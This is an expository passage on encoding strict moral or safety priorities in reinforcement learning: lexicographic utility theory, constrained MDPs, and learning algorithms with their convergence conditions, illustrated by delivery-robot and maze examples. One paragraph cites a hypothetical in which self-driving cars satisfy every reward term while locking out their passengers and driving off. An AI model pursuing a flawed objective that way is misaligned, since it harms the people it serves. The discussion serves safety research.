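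These results concern the ranking of all policies. Finding a reward that makes one chosen policy the best is much easier. Skalse and Abate concede that such a scalar reward exists for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and they call this version of the problem "rather trivial". The lexicographically best policy is often of this kind.

They demand the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also put the imperfect ones in the right order. At a weight of 1000, the robot's best route is A, as it should be. But a policy that takes route C 4.9% of the time and route A otherwise has a risk of 0.0098, slightly below route B's 0.01. The strict order therefore prefers this policy to B, but the weighted sum gives it -6.4 and gives B 0. A robot that hasn't finished learning could move from the safer policy to the riskier one and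 raise its score.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) also judges objectives by the rankings they produce, for the same reason. It compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds none that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize with current techniques. Moving beyond scalar rewards therefore makes optimization harder, and how much added difficulty a designer should accept depends on how far from optimal the trained agent will be.

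### Utility without continuity

Suppose the worst outcome is an injured pedestrian instead of a lost parcel, and the designer would never accept any risk of injury for the sake of punctuality. Continuity requires a gamble between "on time" and "injured" that is exactly as good as "late", but no such gamble exists. The gamble is better than a late parcel if it carries no risk of injury and worse if it carries any. The method for finding utilities therefore fails, because the only candidate for the break-even chance of arriving on time is 1, which would give a late parcel the same utility as one that arrives on time.

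Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). Melvin Hausner developed the theory in 1954, using results that he and J. G. Wendel had published two years earlier. He proved that if a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, then every outcome has a vector utility. The utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' vectors, and the lottery with the lexicographically greater average ranks higher. If continuity also holds, the vectors have a single component and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

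In the example, an injury could have utility $(-1, 0)$, a late parcel $(0, 0)$ and a punctual one $(0, 1)$. A gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of injury and otherwise delivers the parcel on time has utility $(-0.000001,\ 0.999999)$. This is lexicographically below $(0, 0)$, so the designer prefers the late parcel.

Hausner's theorem supports lexicographic orders more strongly than the impossibility proof does, because it shows that a designer who gives up continuity but keeps the other three axioms must use one. Other ways of combining objectives that are not weighted sums, such as imposing constraints or maximizing the worst component, violate at least one of those three axioms.

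The utility vectors are not unique, because adding any multiple of a higher-priority component to a lower one leaves the order unchanged. An injury could just as well have utility $(-1, -100)$, since the second component only matters between lotteries with the same chance of injury, where the extra term is the same for all of them. So this system does not determine how many late parcels an injury is worth.

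Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem for vectors of finite length, which is enough if there are finitely many outcomes. An endless list of harms, each infinitely worse than the one before, would need infinitely many components. Hausner and Wendel introduced lexicographic function spaces that allow for this, and *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes their use for agents with discontinuous values.

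### One outcome that no benefit can offset

Hausner's theorem does not specify how many components a utility needs or what they mean. Shakerinava and colleagues fill this gap for the simplest moral case, in which a single kind of outcome is worse than everything else. Call it $o^\dagger$. Their Safety First axiom requires that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

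$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". A lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. The robot must prefer losing every parcel to a perfect day with a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone. This breaks continuity in the way the punctuality example did, because the comparison flips as soon as the risk is above zero and no break-even point exists. Among the safe outcomes, the axioms still include continuity, so the robot can trade late parcels against battery use as usual.

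From these assumptions they derive the two-part utility that the violation signal matches, with $(-1, 0)$ for the unsafe outcome and 0 in the first place for every safe one. A lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$, and has an expected value of $v$ if it is safe, has utility

$$(\alpha - 1,\ \alpha v)$$

Suppose there is a 1/3 chance of injury, a 1/2 chance of a late parcel worth 4, and a 1/6 chance of a punctual one worth 8. The probability of safety is 2/3, and given safety the parcel is late three times out of four, so its expected value is 5. The utility is $(-1/3,\ 10/3)$, where the second component is the value given safety multiplied by the probability of safety. This multiplication does not affect the order, because the agent compares second components only between equally safe lotteries. The agent therefore ranks lotteries first by the probability of safety and then by the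 value given safety.

A learning agent collects rewards along the way, so the next step is to extend this utility to sequences of events. Shakerinava and colleagues add a memorylessness axiom, under which past events do not change the ranking of what comes next, unless an event is terminal and makes everything after it irrelevant. For an event $e$ that is neither unsafe nor terminal, followed by a sequence $\tau$, the utility is

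$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\ \ (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The term $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest goes safely. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel worth 1, and the rest of its day has a 0.9 chance of being safe and a second component of 4. Without discounting, the total is $(-0.1,\ 0.9 \times 1 + 4) = (-0.1,\ 4.9)$. The parcel adds 0.9 because it counts for nothing on days that end in an injury.

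The axioms imply that the first component has no discount. An injury next week is therefore as bad as one now, which avoids the odd treatment of later injuries under a discounted violation signal. But the axioms also imply that all unsafe outcomes are equally bad and that nothing after one matters, which fits moral rules less well. Injuring ten people is no worse than injuring one, and a robot that has just hit a pedestrian has no reason to avoid hitting another. A designer who cares about the number of victims needs a different first component, such as a count of violations, or several ranked kinds of harm.

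An ordinary MDP with finitely many states always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this remains true for lexicographic MDPs. They keep only the actions in each state that are best for the first component, then repeat this for the second component with the remaining actions. In their illustration, some steps on a small map carry a 0.1 chance of an unsafe event. From one starting point, the optimal policy goes left because that is safer, even though the high reward is on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right.

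The proof assumes that every component has a discount factor below 1, but the paper's safety component is undiscounted, so strictly the theorem does not cover it. The gap is not serious if the second component is discounted, because in a finite problem an agent that always takes an action with the lowest attainable risk ends up with that risk, even without discounting. This would not be true if the first priority were to reach a goal, because the agent could keep the goal within reach forever and never get there.

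### How constraints differ

Constrained MDPs are the most common alternative for safety, but Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a constraint can violate both independence and continuity.

The delivery robot shows the first failure. A limit of 0.005 on its probability of a violation allows route A (worth 2, with no risk) and rules out route B (worth 10, with a risk of 0.01), so the designer prefers A. The designer could instead toss a fair coin each morning and leave the robot in the depot on tails, with no risk and no value. Taking route A on heads then gives an average risk of 0 and an average value of 1. Taking route B on heads gives an average risk of 0.005, which is within the limit, and an average value of 5. The designer now prefers B, although the coin toss doesn't change either route. A lexicographic order ranks A above B in both cases.

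The best policy under a constraint can also depend on how often the agent starts in each place, and it may have to be random. Suppose the robot sometimes starts from an east depot, where it chooses between routes A and B, and sometimes from a west depot, whose only route has no risk. If it starts from each depot half of the time, it can take route B every time it starts in the east, because its average risk is then exactly 0.005. If it always starts in the east, it may take route B only half of the time, so the best policy chooses between A and B at random with equal probability.

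This is uncomfortable for a safety rule, because a pedestrian near the east depot faces a higher risk on the days the robot leaves from there only because the west depot is quiet. It is exactly right for a pollution budget. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, since lexicographic orders give up only continuity and still have simple optimal policies.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

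Some tasks cannot be expressed by a scalar reward for reasons unrelated to priority. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent may take. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, but its state includes only its position.

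A single reward cannot express some rules of equal treatment. Suppose a care robot sees two patients in turn and can give each of them treatment 1 or treatment 2. Both treatments are acceptable, but the patients must get the same one. If a reward makes both "1 and 1" and "2 and 2" optimal, the mixed policies "1 and 2" and "2 and 1" together collect the same total as those two, because both pairs consist of the same four decisions. Neither mixed policy can exceed the optimum, so both must equal it, and the reward cannot favour equal treatment.

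A vector reward with a strict order does not help, because the vectors add up in the same way. Recording in the state which treatment the first patient received fixes the problem. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom, not to continuity, so the example does not support either side in the dispute over priorities.

Other results by Abel and colleagues support using a single reward. Their algorithms determine, in a reasonable amount of computing time, whether a reward exists for a given task in a given finite environment, and construct one if it does. They tried this on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at every step. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious, requiring an agent next to the fire to choose a direction that could not lead into it and wait for a slip to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found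 such a policy with the constructed reward, but only came close with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and -1 for the fire. So a single number can encode a great deal of caution if the designer knows the environment and which behaviour is cautious in it.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, as the delivery robot's weight of 1000 did. Their axioms describe what a designer wants before the environment is specified. A rule meant to hold wherever a robot goes needs that generality, though a company training a robot for one warehouse may not.

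### Whether moral priorities break continuity

A scalar utility can represent a moral rule that satisfies continuity and the other axioms, but not one that satisfies Safety First. The disagreement is over whether any moral rule satisfies Safety First, not over the mathematics.

The rule "do not injure pedestrians" may or may not express a strict priority. A designer may mean that no chance of injury is ever acceptable for the sake of a delivery, or that an injury is so much worse than a late parcel that only a vanishingly small chance of injury is acceptable. The second meaning is a very steep tradeoff with a break-even point.

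An observer cannot tell a strict priority from a large finite penalty by choices alone, because a large enough penalty can account for any finite number of refusals. Suppose a punctual parcel has utility 1, a late one 0 and an injury -10 billion. A designer with these utilities refuses to risk an injury for the sake of punctuality when the chance is one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion, and accepts only when it falls to about one in ten billion. Someone who follows Safety First gives the same answers down to that point.

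The case for a strict priority therefore has to rest on what a rule means, not on how firmly people keep it. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest examples in which a strict reading seems natural, such as keeping an AI system confined to a test environment. But a priority that no benefit can outweigh leads to hard cases when every available action carries some risk of breaking the rule. A designer who accepts even one such risk for an ordinary benefit has given the rule a finite weight.

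## How agents learn a priority order

A designer who does want a strict priority needs an algorithm that can learn one from experience. Most candidates extend Q-learning, which stores an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

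The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The update is based on the Bellman equation, in which the optimal Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The agent can therefore learn about long sequences of actions one step at a time.

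When an agent keeps a separate table for each objective, its updates to each table must take into account which actions the higher priorities allow. Suppose a street leads the delivery robot to a junction, where a shortcut across a crowded square has a task value of 12 and a quiet road has a task value of 8. Ordinary Q-learning bases the street's task value on the 12, although a robot that puts pedestrians first will never take the shortcut.

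### Clipped values

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed an early solution in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). As Tercan and Prabhu describe the algorithm, which they call thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the designer sets a threshold $\tau_i$ for every objective except the last. The agent then learns Q-values clipped at the threshold. Leaving out the average over next states, the clipped values should satisfy

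$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \min\Big(\tau_i,\ r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} \hat Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

where $A_{i-1}(s')$ is the set of actions in state $s'$ that all the higher-priority objectives accept. To choose an action, the agent starts with every available action and keeps those with the highest clipped value on the top objective. Actions that reach the threshold tie, so several may survive. It repeats this with the next objective and the surviving actions, and on the last objective it takes the best action left. Some of the time it acts at random instead, in order to explore.

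The formula resembles a Bellman equation, but clipping the value at each step can give a different result from clipping the full return. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9, and an action leads to a reward of 1 three steps later. The action's return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, which meets the threshold. But the update clips the final step's value to 0.6 before discounting it three times, which gives 0.437, so the agent treats a satisfactory action as unsatisfactory.

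Rewards that arrive along the way cause a different error. Suppose a designer tolerates one violation and sets the threshold at -1. After the agent commits a violation, its Q-values include only future violations, so it again accepts an action that leads to one more. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and others with showing in 2011 that the algorithm fails when the thresholded objective has such rewards, because it can't account for rewards already received.

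### A maze with one bad tile

Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show a previously unnoticed failure. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is in the middle of the top row, with a bad tile between them. The top priority is to reach the goal, which gives a reward and ends the episode. The lower priority is to avoid the bad tile, which carries a penalty of 5. The agent can reach the goal in two steps by crossing the bad tile, or in four by going around it through the right-hand column. A duty to achieve an outcome, such as getting medicine to a patient, has the same structure if a lower-priority rule restricts how the agent achieves it.

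The clipped algorithm doesn't find the sensible policy, which is to go around the bad tile. With discounting, only an action that enters the goal can reach the threshold, because the update discounts the value of every earlier action. Everywhere else, the agent compares actions only by the goal, so it takes the shortest path and ignores the bad tile. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold, even walking into a wall, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. The agent then compares actions only by the bad tile, which it can avoid forever by staying where it is.

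Li and Czarnecki changed the algorithm in a 2019 paper on urban driving. Their version learns full Q-values and accepts every action whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the best one. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Three of the actions at the start then have these values for the goal, on the assumption that the agent takes the shortest way afterwards:

| Action at the start | Steps to the goal | Q-value for the goal |
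|---|---|---|
| Up, onto the bad tile | 2 | 0.9 |
| Down, into the wall | 3 | 0.81 |
| Right, towards the detour | 4 | 0.729 |

With a tolerance below 0.09, only "up" is acceptable and the agent crosses the bad tile. With a tolerance between 0.09 and 0.171, "down" is acceptable too, and the agent walks into the wall because that avoids the penalty. The Q-value for "down" is calculated as if the agent will head for the goal on the next step, but the agent then makes the same comparison and walks into the wall again. A tolerance of 0.171 or more makes the detour acceptable too, but it only ties with walking into the wall, which also avoids the penalty.

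Tercan and Prabhu find a similar conflict in the corner next to the goal. To make the agent enter the goal from there instead of wasting a step, the tolerance must be below 0.1, but the detour requires a tolerance of at least 0.171. Both requirements can be met only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to 1. Even a low discount factor doesn't solve the problem at the start state. Walking into the wall delays the agent by one step and the detour delays it by two, so any tolerance that allows the detour also allows walking into the wall. An agent that breaks ties at random would eventually reach the goal, but one that breaks them by a fixed rule might never get there.

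In a longer maze, four barriers of bad tiles lie between the start and the goal. The first and last have heavy penalties, the middle two have light ones, and going round any of them takes two extra steps. A reasonable agent would go round the heavy barriers and cross the light ones. But a fixed threshold low enough to permit the first detour permits all the later ones, because Q-values rise as the agent approaches the goal. A fixed tolerance that permits the last detour permits all the earlier ones, because discounting means the same two-step delay lowers Q-values less when the goal is further away. In both cases, whether the agent obeys the lesser rule depends on its distance from the goal, which has nothing to do with the rule.

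### Attempts to repair the update

Tercan and Prabhu tried updating the Q-values with the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one, but the policy kept oscillating. They also tried updating the top objective's Q-values with the action that the lower objective would select. In the maze, this correctly lowers the value of wasting a step. But once that value falls below the threshold, the agent stops wasting steps, the value recovers, and the cycle starts again. A buffer stops the agent from acting on these swings, but the final policy then depends on the initial estimates.

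Adding the agent's history to the state works better for some problems. In one example, a driver crosses the country on toll roads with a fixed budget and gains nothing by spending less than all of it. The state records both the current city and the money left. On arrival, the driver receives the enjoyment value of the destination if the tolls were within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspending. This single reward ranks all completed trips exactly as the thresholded order does, and ordinary Q-learning can learn to maximize it. The equivalence holds only when outcomes are known, because an agent that maximizes expected reward will accept a small chance of overspending for a good enough destination.

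With several thresholds, the designer also has to find out how many the agent can meet at once. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding them in order of importance until the problem has no solution, or finding the number by binary search. Either way, it is hard to tell a problem with no solution from one that the agent is slow to learn.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) show in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* that the Bellman equation also fails when the top priority concerns the worst single moment of a journey, such as the closest the robot comes to a pedestrian. Suppose the next step has a danger of 5, and the worst danger after that will be 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected worst danger is 7.5, since the worst is equally likely to be 5 or 10. A one-step calculation uses only the average later danger, which is 5, and so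 gives 5. The agent can also circle forever without penalty, as long as no step is more dangerous than the worst so far. Zhang and colleagues solve the first problem by recording the worst danger so far in the state, and the second by limiting the number of steps.

### Value iteration with slack

If the designer has a model of all the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, the agent does not have to learn by trial and error. Value iteration starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly replaces it with the value of the best action according to the model, until the values settle.

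For lexicographic MDPs with slack, the algorithm by Wray and colleagues runs value iteration for the top objective and keeps, in each state, the actions whose value is close enough to the best. It then runs value iteration for the next objective using only those actions, and repeats this for each lower objective. The robot first finds the best attainable safety value at every junction, removes the streets that fall too far below it, and then plans its deliveries on the streets that remain.

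The slack $\delta$ limits the loss over a whole journey, but the algorithm chooses actions one state at a time. A loss of $\eta$ at every step can add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the algorithm can allow a loss of only $(1-\gamma)\delta$ in each state. At a discount factor of 0.99, a total slack of 1 leaves 0.01 per state. Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray and colleagues proved the algorithm converges to the intended policy if the slacks are suitable, but that suitable slacks are generally too tight to express what users want. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein later found that the algorithm can still be useful with larger slacks, though it loses its guarantees.

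### Nested sets of actions

Skalse and colleagues combine this filtering with learning from experience. Their agent keeps one Q-table per objective and a small tolerance $\delta$. In state $s$ it builds a series of shrinking sets, starting from the set $A_0(s)$ of all available actions:

$$A_i(s) = \Big\{a \in A_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \delta\Big\}$$

For each objective $i$, in order of priority, the agent finds the best remaining action and discards every action that is worse by more than $\delta$ on that objective. After the last objective, it chooses at random among the actions left. With a small probability, which shrinks during training, it skips the filter and tries any action.

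Suppose the junction has three exits. During training, the robot's estimates are slightly off:

| Exit | Rule: true value | Rule: estimate | Task: true value | Task: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 0 | -0.003 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Back lane | 0 | -0.001 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Crowded square | -0.02 | -0.021 | 12 | 12.2 |

The best estimate for the rule is -0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 sets the cutoff at -0.011, which excludes the crowded square. The robot correctly takes the quiet road, which has the higher task value of the two remaining exits. With a tolerance of zero, the quiet road is also excluded because its estimate is 0.002 worse than the back lane's, so the robot takes the back lane. With a tolerance of 0.05, all three exits meet the cutoff and the robot drives through the square.

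The same sets correct the learning update:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

The only change from ordinary Q-learning is that the maximum is taken over just the actions left after the higher priorities are applied. For the street that leads to the junction, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for updating its task value is $0.9 \times 7.9 = 7.11$, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use $0.9 \times 12.2 = 10.98$.

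Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite in number, and the rewards bounded. Either every discount factor is below 1 or every policy eventually ends the episode. The learning rates have to shrink, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, the tolerance must satisfy

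$$0 < \delta < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the true Q-value.

The last condition is best read as requiring the tolerance $\delta$ to be smaller than the smallest non-zero gap between action values. At the junction, that gap is the 0.02 between the crowded square and the other exits. Read literally, the condition would rule out ties, because two actions with equal values make the minimum zero and leave no allowed value for $\delta$. The theorem would then apply only where the top objective alone determines the action, but the paper's supplement treats ties as an ordinary case.

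The proof takes the objectives in order of priority. Lower objectives don't affect the top objective's Q-values, so these converge as in ordinary Q-learning. Once the estimates are close enough, the tolerance includes all true ties and excludes all real differences, and from then on the first filter keeps exactly the optimal actions. The next objective then learns by ordinary Q-learning over the remaining actions. The same argument applies to each later objective.

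Skalse and colleagues admit that the condition on the tolerance is strong, because a designer usually can't work out the smallest gap beforehand. For a safety rule, the designer would need to know the smallest difference in risk between any two actions anywhere in the environment. For larger tolerances they prove bounds on the loss, but only for the top two objectives. They also suggest letting the tolerance shrink slowly to zero, which they expect to work but do not prove. If it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the agent may keep discarding tied actions. They also suggest making the tolerance a fixed proportion of the best Q-value, which helps when nobody knows the scale of the rewards. This works badly for a violation signal, because if some action carries no risk, the best value is 0 and so is the tolerance.

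They describe the 1998 algorithm as a special case of theirs with a tolerance of zero and don't mention clipping. This agrees with Tercan and Prabhu's account only if the thresholds are so high that no value reaches them.

The algorithm doesn't solve the maze. With discounting, the shortest path to the goal is best for the top objective, so a strict order requires the agent to cross the bad tile. Without discounting, the theorem does not apply, because an agent that keeps walking into the wall never ends the episode. Solving the maze requires a top objective that the agent can satisfy in more than one way, and Tercan and Prabhu note that the very small tolerances in this approach rule this out.

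The order adds little computing time. On random problems with 256 or 512 states and a small number of rewards, Skalse and colleagues found that the learning time of all their algorithms grew more slowly than the number of rewards. Exploration is a bigger problem, because the agent has to try every action repeatedly and so breaks the rule many times while learning to keep it. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy only at the end of training. An agent that plans with a model, as in value iteration, can work out the policy before it acts.

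### Multipliers that adapt during training

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$, which determine the probability of each action in each state. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises it fastest. The agent repeatedly estimates the gradient from experience and takes a step in that direction.

Suppose the agent has already trained on the rule objective $K_1$ and reached the level $k_1$. The version by Skalse and colleagues then improves the task objective $K_2$ while keeping the rule near that level:

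$$\max_\theta K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \delta$$

The designer chooses the limit in a constrained MDP, whereas $k_1$ comes from the agent's own training. The agent enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the rule influences each step. If $K_1$ falls below $k_1 - \delta$, the multiplier rises in proportion to the shortfall. If $K_1$ is above that level, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. The tolerance $\delta$ has to be positive so that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, and it shrinks towards zero during training.

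The agent trains on all objectives at once, at different speeds, because training on one after another would be slow. Its value estimates have the largest learning rate, followed by the step size $\beta_1$ for the rule, the multiplier's learning rate, and the step size $\beta_2$ for the task. The ratio of each rate to the one before it must tend to zero. In the long run, each process then behaves as if the faster ones had finished and the slower ones were fixed.

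If the agent adds up the changes to $\theta$, each update with two objectives is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2)\,\nabla K_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla K_2$$

This is a step along a weighted sum of the two objectives. With $\beta_1 = 0.01$, $\beta_2 = 0.001$ and a multiplier of zero, the rule has 10 times the weight of the task. If performance on the rule starts to fall and the multiplier rises to 50, the rule has 60 times the weight. In general, the ratio of the weights is $\beta_1/\beta_2 + \lambda$, which grows without limit because $\beta_2$ must shrink faster than $\beta_1$. But the ratio is finite at any given moment, so a large enough gain for the task can outweigh a loss for the rule. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the weights respond to the agent's performance, so the designer does not have to guess them.

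According to the convergence theorem, if a policy-gradient method with a single reward reaches a local or global optimum under certain conditions, up to some approximation error, then its lexicographic version reaches a local or global lexicographic optimum, respectively. A local optimum is a weak guarantee for a moral rule. If the agent gets stuck at a policy that breaks the rule 5% of the time and no small change improves it, the constraint only keeps the agent from breaking the rule more often than that.

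### Projecting the gradient

In another approach, the agent looks for a step that improves the lower objective without harming the higher ones. A small enough step raises an objective if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that objective's gradient, and lowers it if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The directions a rule permits therefore form a half-space. When the task gradient points outside this half-space, the agent replaces it with the nearest direction on the boundary. This projection removes the part of the task gradient that works against the rule and keeps the rest. Uchibe and Doya used a similar projection in 2008 for a reward with unordered constraints.

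On the boundary, the rate of change of the rule objective is exactly zero, but only at the starting point. A hiker on a round hill who takes a straight step along the contour line ends up slightly lower, because the contour curves away from the step. Suppose the rule objective is $-(x^2+y^2)$ and the parameters are at $(1, 0)$, where its value is -1. The gradient points towards the origin, so the flat direction is parallel to the y-axis. A step of length 0.1 leads to $(1, 0.1)$, where the value is -1.01. Ten such steps, with the flat direction recalculated before each one, lower it to -1.1. Shorter steps make the drop smaller but don't eliminate it.

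Tercan and Prabhu therefore replace the half-space with a narrower cone. A step must make an angle of at most $90° - \Delta$ with the gradient of each protected objective, so it always points at least slightly uphill. In the example, a margin of 5 degrees turns the step slightly inwards, and a step of length 0.1 improves the value to about -0.993. With this margin, steps longer than about 0.17 still lower the value because of the curvature. In general, the largest safe step is proportional to $\sin\Delta$, so it shrinks to zero as the cone widens into a half-space.

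Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm goes through the objectives in order and finds the first that is still below its threshold, or the last if all the thresholds are met. It takes the gradient of that objective and projects it onto the cone of each higher-priority objective in turn. The agent steps in the resulting direction if it lies in all the cones; otherwise the algorithm stops. They prove that when the objectives are smooth and concave and the steps are small enough, each step raises the current objective without lowering any above it, and the steps continue until no sufficiently safe direction exists.

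Keeping the top-priority function above its threshold by a margin can leave the lower-priority function worse off. On a test problem with two simple functions, the top one had a threshold of -0.5. The algorithm ignored the lower function until the top one reached its threshold, and then improved the lower one to -0.580. By then the top function had risen to -0.450, higher than necessary. When the algorithm protected the top function only near its threshold, the lower function reached -0.554 and the top one finished at -0.496, but the path zigzagged because the algorithm repeatedly gave up too much of the top function's value and had to correct it.

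The agent judges a policy by whole episodes from the starting position, so it needs no threshold for each state and avoids the trap in the maze. On a similar maze, it learned in four of ten runs to reach the goal without touching a bad tile.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to half-spaces but changes how the agent finds the direction. When there are several protected objectives, projecting onto one half-space can push the direction out of another. Suppose the gradients, from highest to lowest priority, are $(1,0,0)$, $(-1,1,0)$ and $(1,-2,5)$. The lowest gradient agrees with the highest, but projecting it onto the middle one's half-space gives $(-0.5,-0.5,5)$, which works against the highest. Tercan and Prabhu's single pass would end with this direction if the margin were small or zero. However, the direction $(0,0,5)$ improves the lowest objective without harming either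 of the higher ones.

Qiu and colleagues find such directions with Dykstra's algorithm, a method from the 1980s that cycles through the half-spaces, keeping track of earlier corrections, until it settles on the nearest direction that lies in every half-space. In a navigation task with three objectives, this took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. With about a hundred objectives, the algorithm was no longer faster.

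The nearest permitted direction usually lies on a flat boundary whenever objectives conflict, so the problem of the curved hill returns. The convergence theorem in the paper requires a step size of at most

$$\min_i \frac{2\, g_i \cdot d}{L_i \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

where $d$ is the direction of the step, $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, and $L_i$ measures how sharply that objective can curve. On the boundary of objective $i$, $g_i \cdot d$ is zero and so is the largest permitted step. This happens with the direction $(0,0,5)$ above. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for steps of any useful size in exactly the cases where the priority matters.

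In practice, Qiu and colleagues use a schedule called subproblem exploration. Before each update, the agent draws a number $N$ at random, ignores every objective below the $N$th and looks for the best permitted direction for the $N$th. If there is none, it moves up one objective and tries again. With two objectives, at least half of the updates work only on the top one. These updates can recover losses to the top objective from updates on the other, so the agent restores the priority over many steps even if individual steps violate it.

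### Requirements and guarantees

| Method | What the designer must supply | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded Q-learning (Gábor and colleagues) | A threshold for every objective but the last | No general convergence |
| Value iteration with slack (Wray and colleagues) | A model of the environment and a slack for each objective | The intended policy, if the slacks are small enough |
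| Lexicographic Q-learning (Skalse and colleagues) | A tolerance below the smallest non-zero gap between Q-values | A lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems, after unlimited exploration |
| Lexicographic policy gradient (Skalse and colleagues) | Learning rates that separate in the right order and a shrinking tolerance | A local or global lexicographic optimum, depending on the single-reward method, up to approximation error |
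| Cone projection (Tercan and Prabhu) | Thresholds, a margin for the cones and a small enough step size | No loss on objectives that have met their thresholds, if all objectives are smooth and concave |
| Half-space projection (Qiu and colleagues) | A step size, but no thresholds or tolerances by default | A local or global lexicographic optimum, under a step-size limit that is zero on the boundary |

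## Whether a weighted sum can keep the order

All these algorithms are more complicated than a weighted sum, so a designer might prefer to keep ordinary Q-learning and make the penalty for violations enormous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, treat this as almost trivial. They imagine a verifier that checks a whole sequence of events and returns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic. They write that subtracting "a very large scalar" from almost any reward whenever the verifier returns 0 is enough to align that reward with the verifier.

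They think the hard part is writing the verifier as a computer program. In their example, a fleet of self-driving cars earns reward for avoiding accidents, driving at the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop, the confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed. Anyone watching would see that something had gone wrong, but no term in the reward covers it. A lexicographic order doesn't help with a missing rule either, so a fair comparison with a weighted sum has to assume that the violation signal is correct.

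### How large is large enough

Suppose the agent has a finite list of policies, each with a rule value $V_{\text{rule}}$ and a task value $V_{\text{task}}$. Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest task values, and let $g$ be the smallest non-zero difference between two rule values. The designer gives the rule a weight $w$ greater than $D/g$. If policy $\pi$ does better on the rule than policy $\pi'$, then

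$$w\big(V_{\text{rule}}(\pi) - V_{\text{rule}}(\pi')\big) \;\ge\; wg \;>\; D \;\ge\; V_{\text{task}}(\pi') - V_{\text{task}}(\pi)$$

so $\pi$ also has the higher weighted sum. If the two policies tie on the rule, the rule terms cancel and the task value decides. The weighted sum therefore reproduces the whole lexicographic order of the list.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so with a weight of this size, the lexicographically best of them also has the highest weighted sum. That policy still comes first if the agent can randomize. But randomizing lets the agent mix an arbitrarily small amount of risk into any policy, so there is no longer a smallest gap, and the weighted sum can still put policies further down the list in the wrong order, as it did for the robot that mixed routes A and C.

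Operations researchers call a strict ranking "preemptive" and a weighted sum "nonpreemptive", and have long studied how the two relate. One example is *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming: Relationships and counterexamples* (1983).

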